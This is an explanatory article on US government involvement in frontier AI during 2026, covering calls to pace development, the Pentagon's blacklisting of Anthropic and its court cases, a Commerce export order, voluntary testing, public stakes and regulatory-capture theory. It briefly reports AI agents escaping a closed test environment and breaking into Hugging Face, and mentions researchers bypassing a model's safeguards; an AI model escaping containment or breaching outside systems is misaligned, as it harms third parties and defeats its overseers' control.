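# Government Involvement in Frontier AI: Regulatory Capture, Competition with China and the Public Interest

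## Frontier AI, its developers and the dispute over the state's role

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of private companies, most of them American, do nearly all of that work. Governments are increasingly involved. They write rules for developers, test and buy models, and occasionally block one. Some proposals would put the work under state ownership. Critics expect government involvement to shelter the leading companies from competition or give China an advantage. Defenders answer that neither companies nor markets can manage the risks alone.

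### The exchange of September 2026

Both positions became public over a single weekend. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI systems were doing a growing part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. During testing, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

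Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give employee-level access to independent evaluators, which are outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety practices. The company committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Amodei claimed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. Pacing does not mean a halt to training. He had already argued in June for government power to block dangerous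 models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Two rivals agreed within hours. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also called xAI), wrote "Dario is right", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. They agreed about pace but not about the state's role in it. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk had told the Economist over the summer that officials without deep technical understanding would find it hard to judge whether a model was fit for release. He suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two instead, according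 to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

President Donald Trump replied on the Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, note that he accepted the need for some regulation without describing any, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about "things that won't happen".

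David Sacks took a different position. Sacks is a technology investor who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He wrote that he supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He opposed suspending antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel". He also opposed an approval regime, under which a company could not train or release a model without an authority's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the companies, since makers have a reason to be careful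 if people injured by their products can sue them for compensation.

The administration's next step was closer to Sacks's position than to Amodei's. On 29 September Trump announced that he and a large group of AI executives had signed a voluntary accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The headline of *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes the accord's force fairly, because a company that breaks it may suffer embarrassment, but the accord alone gives regulators nothing to enforce.

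All of these men had something at stake. Amodei and Altman run companies that would lose ground if they slowed down alone, but much less if their rivals slowed too. Trump faced midterm elections in which AI and its data centres were already a campaign issue. Sacks invests in the industry whose regulation he was resisting. These interests are a reason to test their claims, but they do not show that any of the claims were wrong.

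### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose system that can write software, summarise a contract and operate a web browser. Its developer trains it by using computers to adjust billions of numerical values, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit vast quantities of data and then meet further tests of usefulness. The frontier moves with every release, so any law aimed at it needs a threshold of computing power, revenue or capability above which the law applies. A threshold that covers three companies one year may cover thirty a few years later.

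Few organisations have the chips, capital and talent to develop frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, and developers depend heavily on one American company, Nvidia, to design them. Developers must also pay for processors, buildings and electricity before they know how good the model will be, which rules out most firms that cannot raise billions of dollars. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards share offerings that ABC News described as potentially record-breaking, though OpenAI postponed its own beyond the end of the year while it continued its safety work.

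The people who know how to train such models form a small circle. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned on safety grounds a few days before Amodei's essay, had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body to test frontier models, and he expects that the industry would have to fund it so that it could attract skilled staff and afford the computing power.

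These obstacles existed before any government wrote rules for frontier AI, so the small number of frontier companies is not by itself evidence that regulation has kept others out.

The leading American developers and their models are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with most of the American frontier models, a count that is hard to defend because it leaves out Google. Meta and Microsoft also build large models. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, while Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. China's best-known developers include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. The American companies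 are ahead, but the size of their lead, meaning the time a follower needs to match the leader's present capability, is disputed.

Chinese developers have released many of their strong models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch how customers use a model, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to the downloaded copies. Other companies can also train those copies further and build products on them. Sacks said that two American companies, the startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. He pointed out that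 they can do so on their own machines, without sending any data to China. Open weights thus make it cheaper for companies that could never train a frontier model from scratch to enter the market, and they prevent rules that work by instructing the developer from controlling the released copies.

### Harm to outsiders and the pressure to keep up

The case for a role for the state rests on two ideas from economics. One is the negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. The price of using a model reflects what the customer gains and what the developer spends, and neither has to count the harm the model may do to others. Suppose that a release would earn its developer $1 billion and carries a 1% chance of doing $300 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $3 billion, three times the gain, yet a developer that bears none of it still gains by going ahead.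 The Hugging Face incident followed this pattern on a small scale, since OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the break-in. By Amodei's own account it injured nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it is good evidence that such harm can reach outsiders, but not of how large the harm could become. His figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, for a more capable group of agents that took over the internet within six to twelve months, was a forecast. Liability of the kind Sacks favours would put some of the cost back on the developer, but no more than the developer owns, so it is weakest for the largest disasters.

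The other idea is that competition can penalise a company for being careful alone. Suppose two developers can each either spend extra months on safety or release at once. Each values the outcome at 3 if both take care and at 2 if both rush. If only one takes care, it gets 0, because customers, investors and staff move to its rival, which gets 4. Each company then does better by rushing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the company that rushes alone instead gets only 2.5, because it too must live with a more dangerous technology, care becomes the better choice for any company that can trust its rival to take care as well.

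The right government response depends on which of these two situations the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking a promise of restraint, so the promise needs a penalty behind it. If only trust is missing, a reliable way to check on rivals may be enough, and the independent evaluators in Amodei's plan are meant to provide one. Some evidence supports this more hopeful reading. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that one market-leading developer has publicly said it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same, though this promise has not yet been tested. The pressure itself is well attested. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, by Stanciuc's count, signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development, and the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure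 not to unilaterally slow".

Acting together also carries a legal risk. On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the executives' statements of 12 September formed part of an illegal agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down individually. Sacks also advises companies to do this, but a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage against its competitors.

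### Four questions

**Do rules entrench incumbents?** Incumbents here are companies already established at the frontier. Sacks said that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry steers its own regulation to serve itself rather than the public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a suspicious reader could take as an admission of self-interest. Trump was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and concluded that the whole thing was a hoax. The same rule is unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and secure their position, so its effect depends heavily on what it requires and of whom.

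Trump's reply is a short form of the race argument, the claim that a country should not restrain its AI developers because a rival would then overtake it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. Amodei answered that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. Coxon hoped that Chinese researchers, who face the same technical problem, would agree to slow down too. Whether a given rule would help China depends on the size of the American lead, how much the rule would reduce it, and what China would do in the meantime.

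**Can the risks be managed without them?** Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws were necessary. Nvidia sells the chips used to develop AI, so it benefits from faster development. Zuckerberg cited the "significant liability" that AI companies already face. Both arguments assume that a developer's interests are close enough to everyone else's. Whether they are depends on how much of the harm a developer would have to pay for and how far it would fall behind competitors by being careful, the two mechanisms described above.

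**Whom does a government represent?** *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces a post of 14 September in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same week Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to act at once to slow development, so elected officials disagreed even about what the American public needed. Most of the people whom a frontier model could help or harm cannot vote in the United States. Nadella asked for "broad representation across the ecosystem, countries, and fields", but no existing government has a mandate from such a constituency.

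## The forms government involvement takes

Government involvement in frontier AI can mean a reporting requirement, a purchase or a takeover, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. The forms below differ in what the state gains.

| Form | What the state gains | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information | Developers report test results, incidents or large computing clusters |
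| Testing and approval | A veto, if release depends on the result | An authority examines a model before its release |
| Procurement | Bargaining power | Agencies buy models and negotiate the terms of use |
| Emergency powers, security designations, export orders | Compulsion | Officials order a company to supply a model, or cut off its customers |
| Equity | A share of profits | The state holds shares, with or without votes |
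| Ownership or a state project | Command | Officials direct the development themselves |

Disclosure is the least demanding form of involvement for developers. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their safety-test results and large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some American states and the European Union have their own disclosure laws.

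Information alone does not give officials the power to delay or block a release. Testing gives them that power only if a bad result can hold up the release. If the developer may ignore the result, the test only informs officials. Sacks's objection to an approval regime therefore does not apply to voluntary tests, although these can become an approval regime if developers face serious consequences for refusing them.

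Ownership and control of a company are separate, and a state can have either one without the other. Suppose the US government held 5% of a developer's stock in non-voting shares. If the developer paid out $10 billion to its shareholders, the Treasury would receive $500 million, but the shares would not let officials appoint a director, postpone a release or demand a test result. If the developer reinvested all its profits, the Treasury would receive nothing until it sold the shares. A large customer can demand changes to the product without owning shares, because the developer does not want to lose the contract. A government has more leverage than an ordinary customer because it can also threaten the developer's business with other customers. The Pentagon used both kinds of pressure on Anthropic in February 2026.

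### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not directly see how the military used its model.

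In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

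Hegseth argued that decisions about military operations belong to the elected officials and officers who answer for them, not to a software supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei assured the department that the company did not object. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier's permission in the middle of a war, but that is a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

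At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other federal agencies from working with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to the armed forces and the second as indispensable to them. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

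On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

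Hegseth's ban on contractors turned bargaining into compulsion. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million in revenue from that contract over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut the estimate in court. Anthropic still kept its terms. The Pentagon benefited more from being able to choose other suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other companies never raised such concerns, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss.

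### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. The first, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use that supplier to sabotage them. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the one under the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington.

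In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating its constitutional right to free speech, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had the access to do this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

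Lin also considered how officials had behaved. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos. Officials who feared sabotage would have been unlikely to do either. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

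The Washington court was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable to designate a company that refused to allow the disputed uses (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented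 over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand, but they also weighed the danger differently. In San Francisco, Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The installed model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. This is good evidence against the fear that Anthropic could control an installed model remotely. Katsas described something closer to the fear that Anthropic would build unwanted limits into its next model. Testing gives less protection against that, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

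Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, but the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. In early September, Michael insisted that the company remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. A few days later, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described the Pentagon's fast-tracked move to other models.

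On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that, if the ruling stands, the government can punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could do so and still rule against Anthropic.

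### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

While one part of the government was in court against Anthropic, others were using its newest model, Mythos. Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both those who repair systems and those who attack them. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners, and the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it, according to news reports in April. The company later offered the public a related model, Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse.

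On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before making Mythos or Fable available to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone worldwide.

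Another American company prompted the restriction by warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, public reporting identified that company as Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify so broad a restriction. Outsiders could not easily judge this claim because the government disclosed neither its evidence nor the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out.

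The order's legal basis was new in several ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that could reach foreign military-intelligence services. Earlier controls had covered the transfer of a model's weights or source code. Lutnick's letter treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded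 the department's authority.

Mayer Brown is a law firm that advises companies on such controls, so it has a commercial interest in the uncertainty it describes. Still, it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services. It questions whether that concern justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

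On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off until 30 June, when Commerce ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of government measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored Fable worldwide, and that Lutnick said his department had spent the two weeks making sure of the model's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model behaves as its developers or users intend. Lutnick used it to mean agreement with US interests, which a customer in Canada or India may not share.

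For 18 days, officials had a veto over a frontier model that its developer had already judged fit for release. The June order shows that they can exercise such control without a new law or a published standard. A law creating an approval regime would at least have to define which models it covered, who decided and how a developer could appeal.

### The executive order and federal testing

Ten days before the Commerce letter, the administration had chosen a voluntary arrangement in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI and security. The order rejects licensing and approval before release. It sets up a 30-day voluntary process in which developers of the most capable models can give the government access before public release. Officials then run classified tests, under protections for the developer's confidential information. The administration had withdrawn an earlier version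 of the order in late May and then issued this slightly modified one, which The Cairo Review takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it when xAI, Google and Microsoft also agreed to voluntary evaluations. The department announced the new agreements on a web page, which it took down shortly afterwards.

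How voluntary the process is depends on what happens to companies that refuse. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, another developer said it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a framework under the executive order and a "repeatable process" for later releases. No law required the company to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its products worldwide overnight. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and regular consultation about launches.

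The administration has not published the security framework meant to govern these tests. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid would help someone who wanted to do so. But officials could still publish the rules, including which capabilities make a model subject to testing, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. Without those rules, developers cannot know in advance whether their models will cause alarm, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a formal control, so that all developers would know the threshold.

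Advocates of stricter safety rules object that developers can decline the tests, while opponents of regulation object that the tests get everyone used to officials deciding what companies may release. Both can be right, because a company could skip the tests when no one is watching closely, while one that officials already distrust finds them compulsory in practice.

### Public shares in private developers

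Equity would give the public a financial claim on AI rather than a say over it. The administration has experience with both. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. The same year, when a Japanese company bought US Steel, the government took a "golden share" that pays no dividends but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

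In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers. OpenAI's suggestions that summer included a 5% stake and a public wealth fund, which would hold investments for the whole population. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill. These ideas share the premise that if AI makes a few companies immensely valuable, the public should receive part of the gain.

Whether a stake would achieve that depends on its terms. If the state buys shares at the market price, it profits only if they later rise, whereas shares that companies hand over without payment transfer wealth at once. A fund that pays cash to households spreads the gains more directly than one whose income goes into the general budget. Without voting rights, officials could collect money but not influence safety. Even with 5% of the votes, they could seldom outvote a founder or a large investor, so they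 could do little to restrain a company that wanted to rush.

A stake also changes the state's incentives. If the Treasury owned shares in a developer, a rule that delayed a release would reduce the value of the government's own holding. Officials might then be more willing to spare companies the government partly owns, or to burden competitors it does not own. This may partly explain OpenAI's interest in the idea, since a friendly government shareholder could be worth more to the company than the 5% it would give up. That possibility is a reason to separate the body that holds the shares from the one that writes the rules, but it does not make the proposal a bad one.

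### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is growing state control over private AI companies without state ownership. The Cairo Review argues that it is already under way in the United States and expects it to advance in stages. The state first monitors companies through reporting and tests, then requires its permission for some training or releases. Classified development, secure facilities and priority for the government's needs follow. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

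The magazine identifies four developments that could speed this up: a model that crosses a widely recognised line in hacking, biology or automated research; a major advance that officials learn of too late; military dependence on frontier models; and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. In its view, the most likely result resembles the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and priority access for the government in an emergency. A government takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and constitutional rights, and the companies' frontier work is closely tied to their other businesses.

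Those obstacles matter mainly while officials regard AI as one important industry among several. A government convinced that a single system could decide a war would probably find the money and the legal arguments. In Congress, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

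The events of 2026 only loosely fit the idea of stages. The Commerce Department imposed a condition on release and dropped it within three weeks. The Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work and then spent months removing it. A judge struck down the most sweeping measures against Anthropic, and another court upheld a narrower one. State control has grown overall, but officials have mostly imposed it in response to particular alarms or disputes, and courts and commercial pressure have sometimes reduced it. This makes it harder to predict than a steady progression would be.

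### What is binding in December 2026

No federal measure described here gives the government a general power to approve frontier models. The June executive order, CAISI's tests and the accord that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September are all voluntary. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause binds only companies that choose to sell to it. The Commerce Department's order was compulsory and has ended, but the department has not given up the legal theory behind it. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force against Anthropic while the company seeks a rehearing.

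The compulsory measures of 2026 therefore fell on a single company, and the measures meant for the whole industry carried no legal penalty. This leaves a great deal to the judgment of individual officials. A developer that complies with every published rule may still lose its foreign customers because of one letter, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who might sign it. The general rules that have legal force come from American states and the European Union.

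## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as an industry consistently or repeatedly steering the regulation that covers it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. This can happen when legislators write a law or when an agency applies it. Critics of AI regulation expect the leading developers to win over officials, so that the rules end up protecting those developers.

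Many people use "regulatory capture" more loosely, to mean corruption, lobbying or any regulation that disappoints them. An accusation of capture in this loose sense is easy to make and nearly impossible to test.

### Stigler's argument

The classic theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to correct market failures.

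Stigler began with a resource that only the state has, the power to coerce. An industry can profit from that power in four ways. The state can subsidise it, keep new competitors out, fix prices, and help or hinder related products. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

An industry would usually rather have a barrier against newcomers than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if existing refiners had not had to share it with every new refiner.

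The public puts up with this because each person loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million people to five firms, so that each person loses $1 and each firm gains $20 million. Just reading about the rule takes time worth more than a dollar, so most people sensibly ignore it. A firm that spends $5 million on lobbying comes out $15 million ahead, even if the other four pay nothing. To match that spending, the rule's opponents would have to persuade five million people to give up the whole dollar they hoped to save, when each would benefit just as much if the others paid instead.

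Elections do not correct the imbalance, because voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues and will seldom switch sides over a policy that costs them a dollar. Politicians also need money, campaign workers and votes, which an organised industry can supply. A legislator who refuses to do an industry a favour makes a determined enemy and earns little gratitude from anyone else.

The argument is weaker when the losers are few and rich. If the same $100 million came from four large companies, each would lose $25 million and could afford its own lobbyists. A rule that slowed frontier AI would take money from chipmakers, investors and rival developers, who can defend themselves, so it would fit Stigler's pattern much less well than a rule that exposed the public to slightly more risk.

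Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits for lorries where railway journeys were short, and lorries competed most with trains on short journeys. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation, that states with long railway journeys may have allowed heavier lorries because they were thinly populated and the lorries endangered fewer people. The theory also does not easily explain how regulation begins and ends. A retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, points out that industries have opposed new regulations too often to have plausibly acquired them all.

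### Votes and moral allies

Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, corrected the impression that the winning industry gets everything it wants. In his model, officials want the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit from a rule. The probability that a beneficiary supports the official is f, and the probability that a loser opposes the official is h. A bigger transfer to the beneficiaries raises both probabilities, but each extra dollar wins less support and provokes more opposition than the last. The official stops increasing the transfer when the support gained from another dollar equals the opposition it provokes.

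That point comes before the industry's profit reaches its maximum. Suppose a group of airlines would earn most by charging $200 for a ticket. Close to that price, a $1 cut barely reduces their profit, because extra passengers nearly make up for the lower fare, but it pleases everyone who flies. An official who needs votes will therefore hold the fare below $200, and may also win over some customers by giving them a special low fare. So neither a concession to consumers nor a concession to industry is enough to show whether an official has been captured.

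When the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations in 1976, he found that some businesses wanted to keep costly rules he had expected them to oppose. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a measure that also enriched the bootleggers.

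People often apply the comparison to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It explains how a coalition can pass a law, but doesn't show whether the law is good. The Baptists were right if Sunday drinking did serious harm, even if bootleggers profited from the ban.

### Information, outlook and weakened rules

Companies can also influence officials without buying their support. Regulators of a complicated technology depend on companies for facts, and a company can choose which facts to supply. Regulators who depend on industry in this way are not necessarily captured, however. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's 2014 volume, draws on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that honest regulators may make decisions that look favourable to industry because they need its specialised knowledge.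 Those decisions may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

Regulators who spend their careers among the people they regulate may also come to think like them. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. The regulators sincerely believe they are serving the public, so there may be no bribe or promise of a job to discover. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but require evidence that companies deliberately tried to shape the regulators' outlook for their own gain. Otherwise, any change in prevailing ideas that happened to suit business would count as capture.

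An 1892 letter illustrates how easily people mistake suspicion of capture for evidence of it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more often as it aged. Scholars and a US senator have cited the letter as evidence of early capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter, and that only the commission's later conduct could confirm it.

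In corrosive capture, an industry gets officials to weaken a rule, stop enforcing it or never write it, whereas Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now the more common kind, because many modern rules on health, safety and the environment impose costs on whole industries. Companies find it easier to unite behind lower costs for everyone than behind a barrier that helps some of them and hurts others. One possible tool is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies used it to exempt national banks from state mortgage laws. A rule's open repeal by an elected legislature is less likely to count as corrosive capture than an agency quietly weakening the rule or ceasing to enforce it, because voters can punish the legislators.

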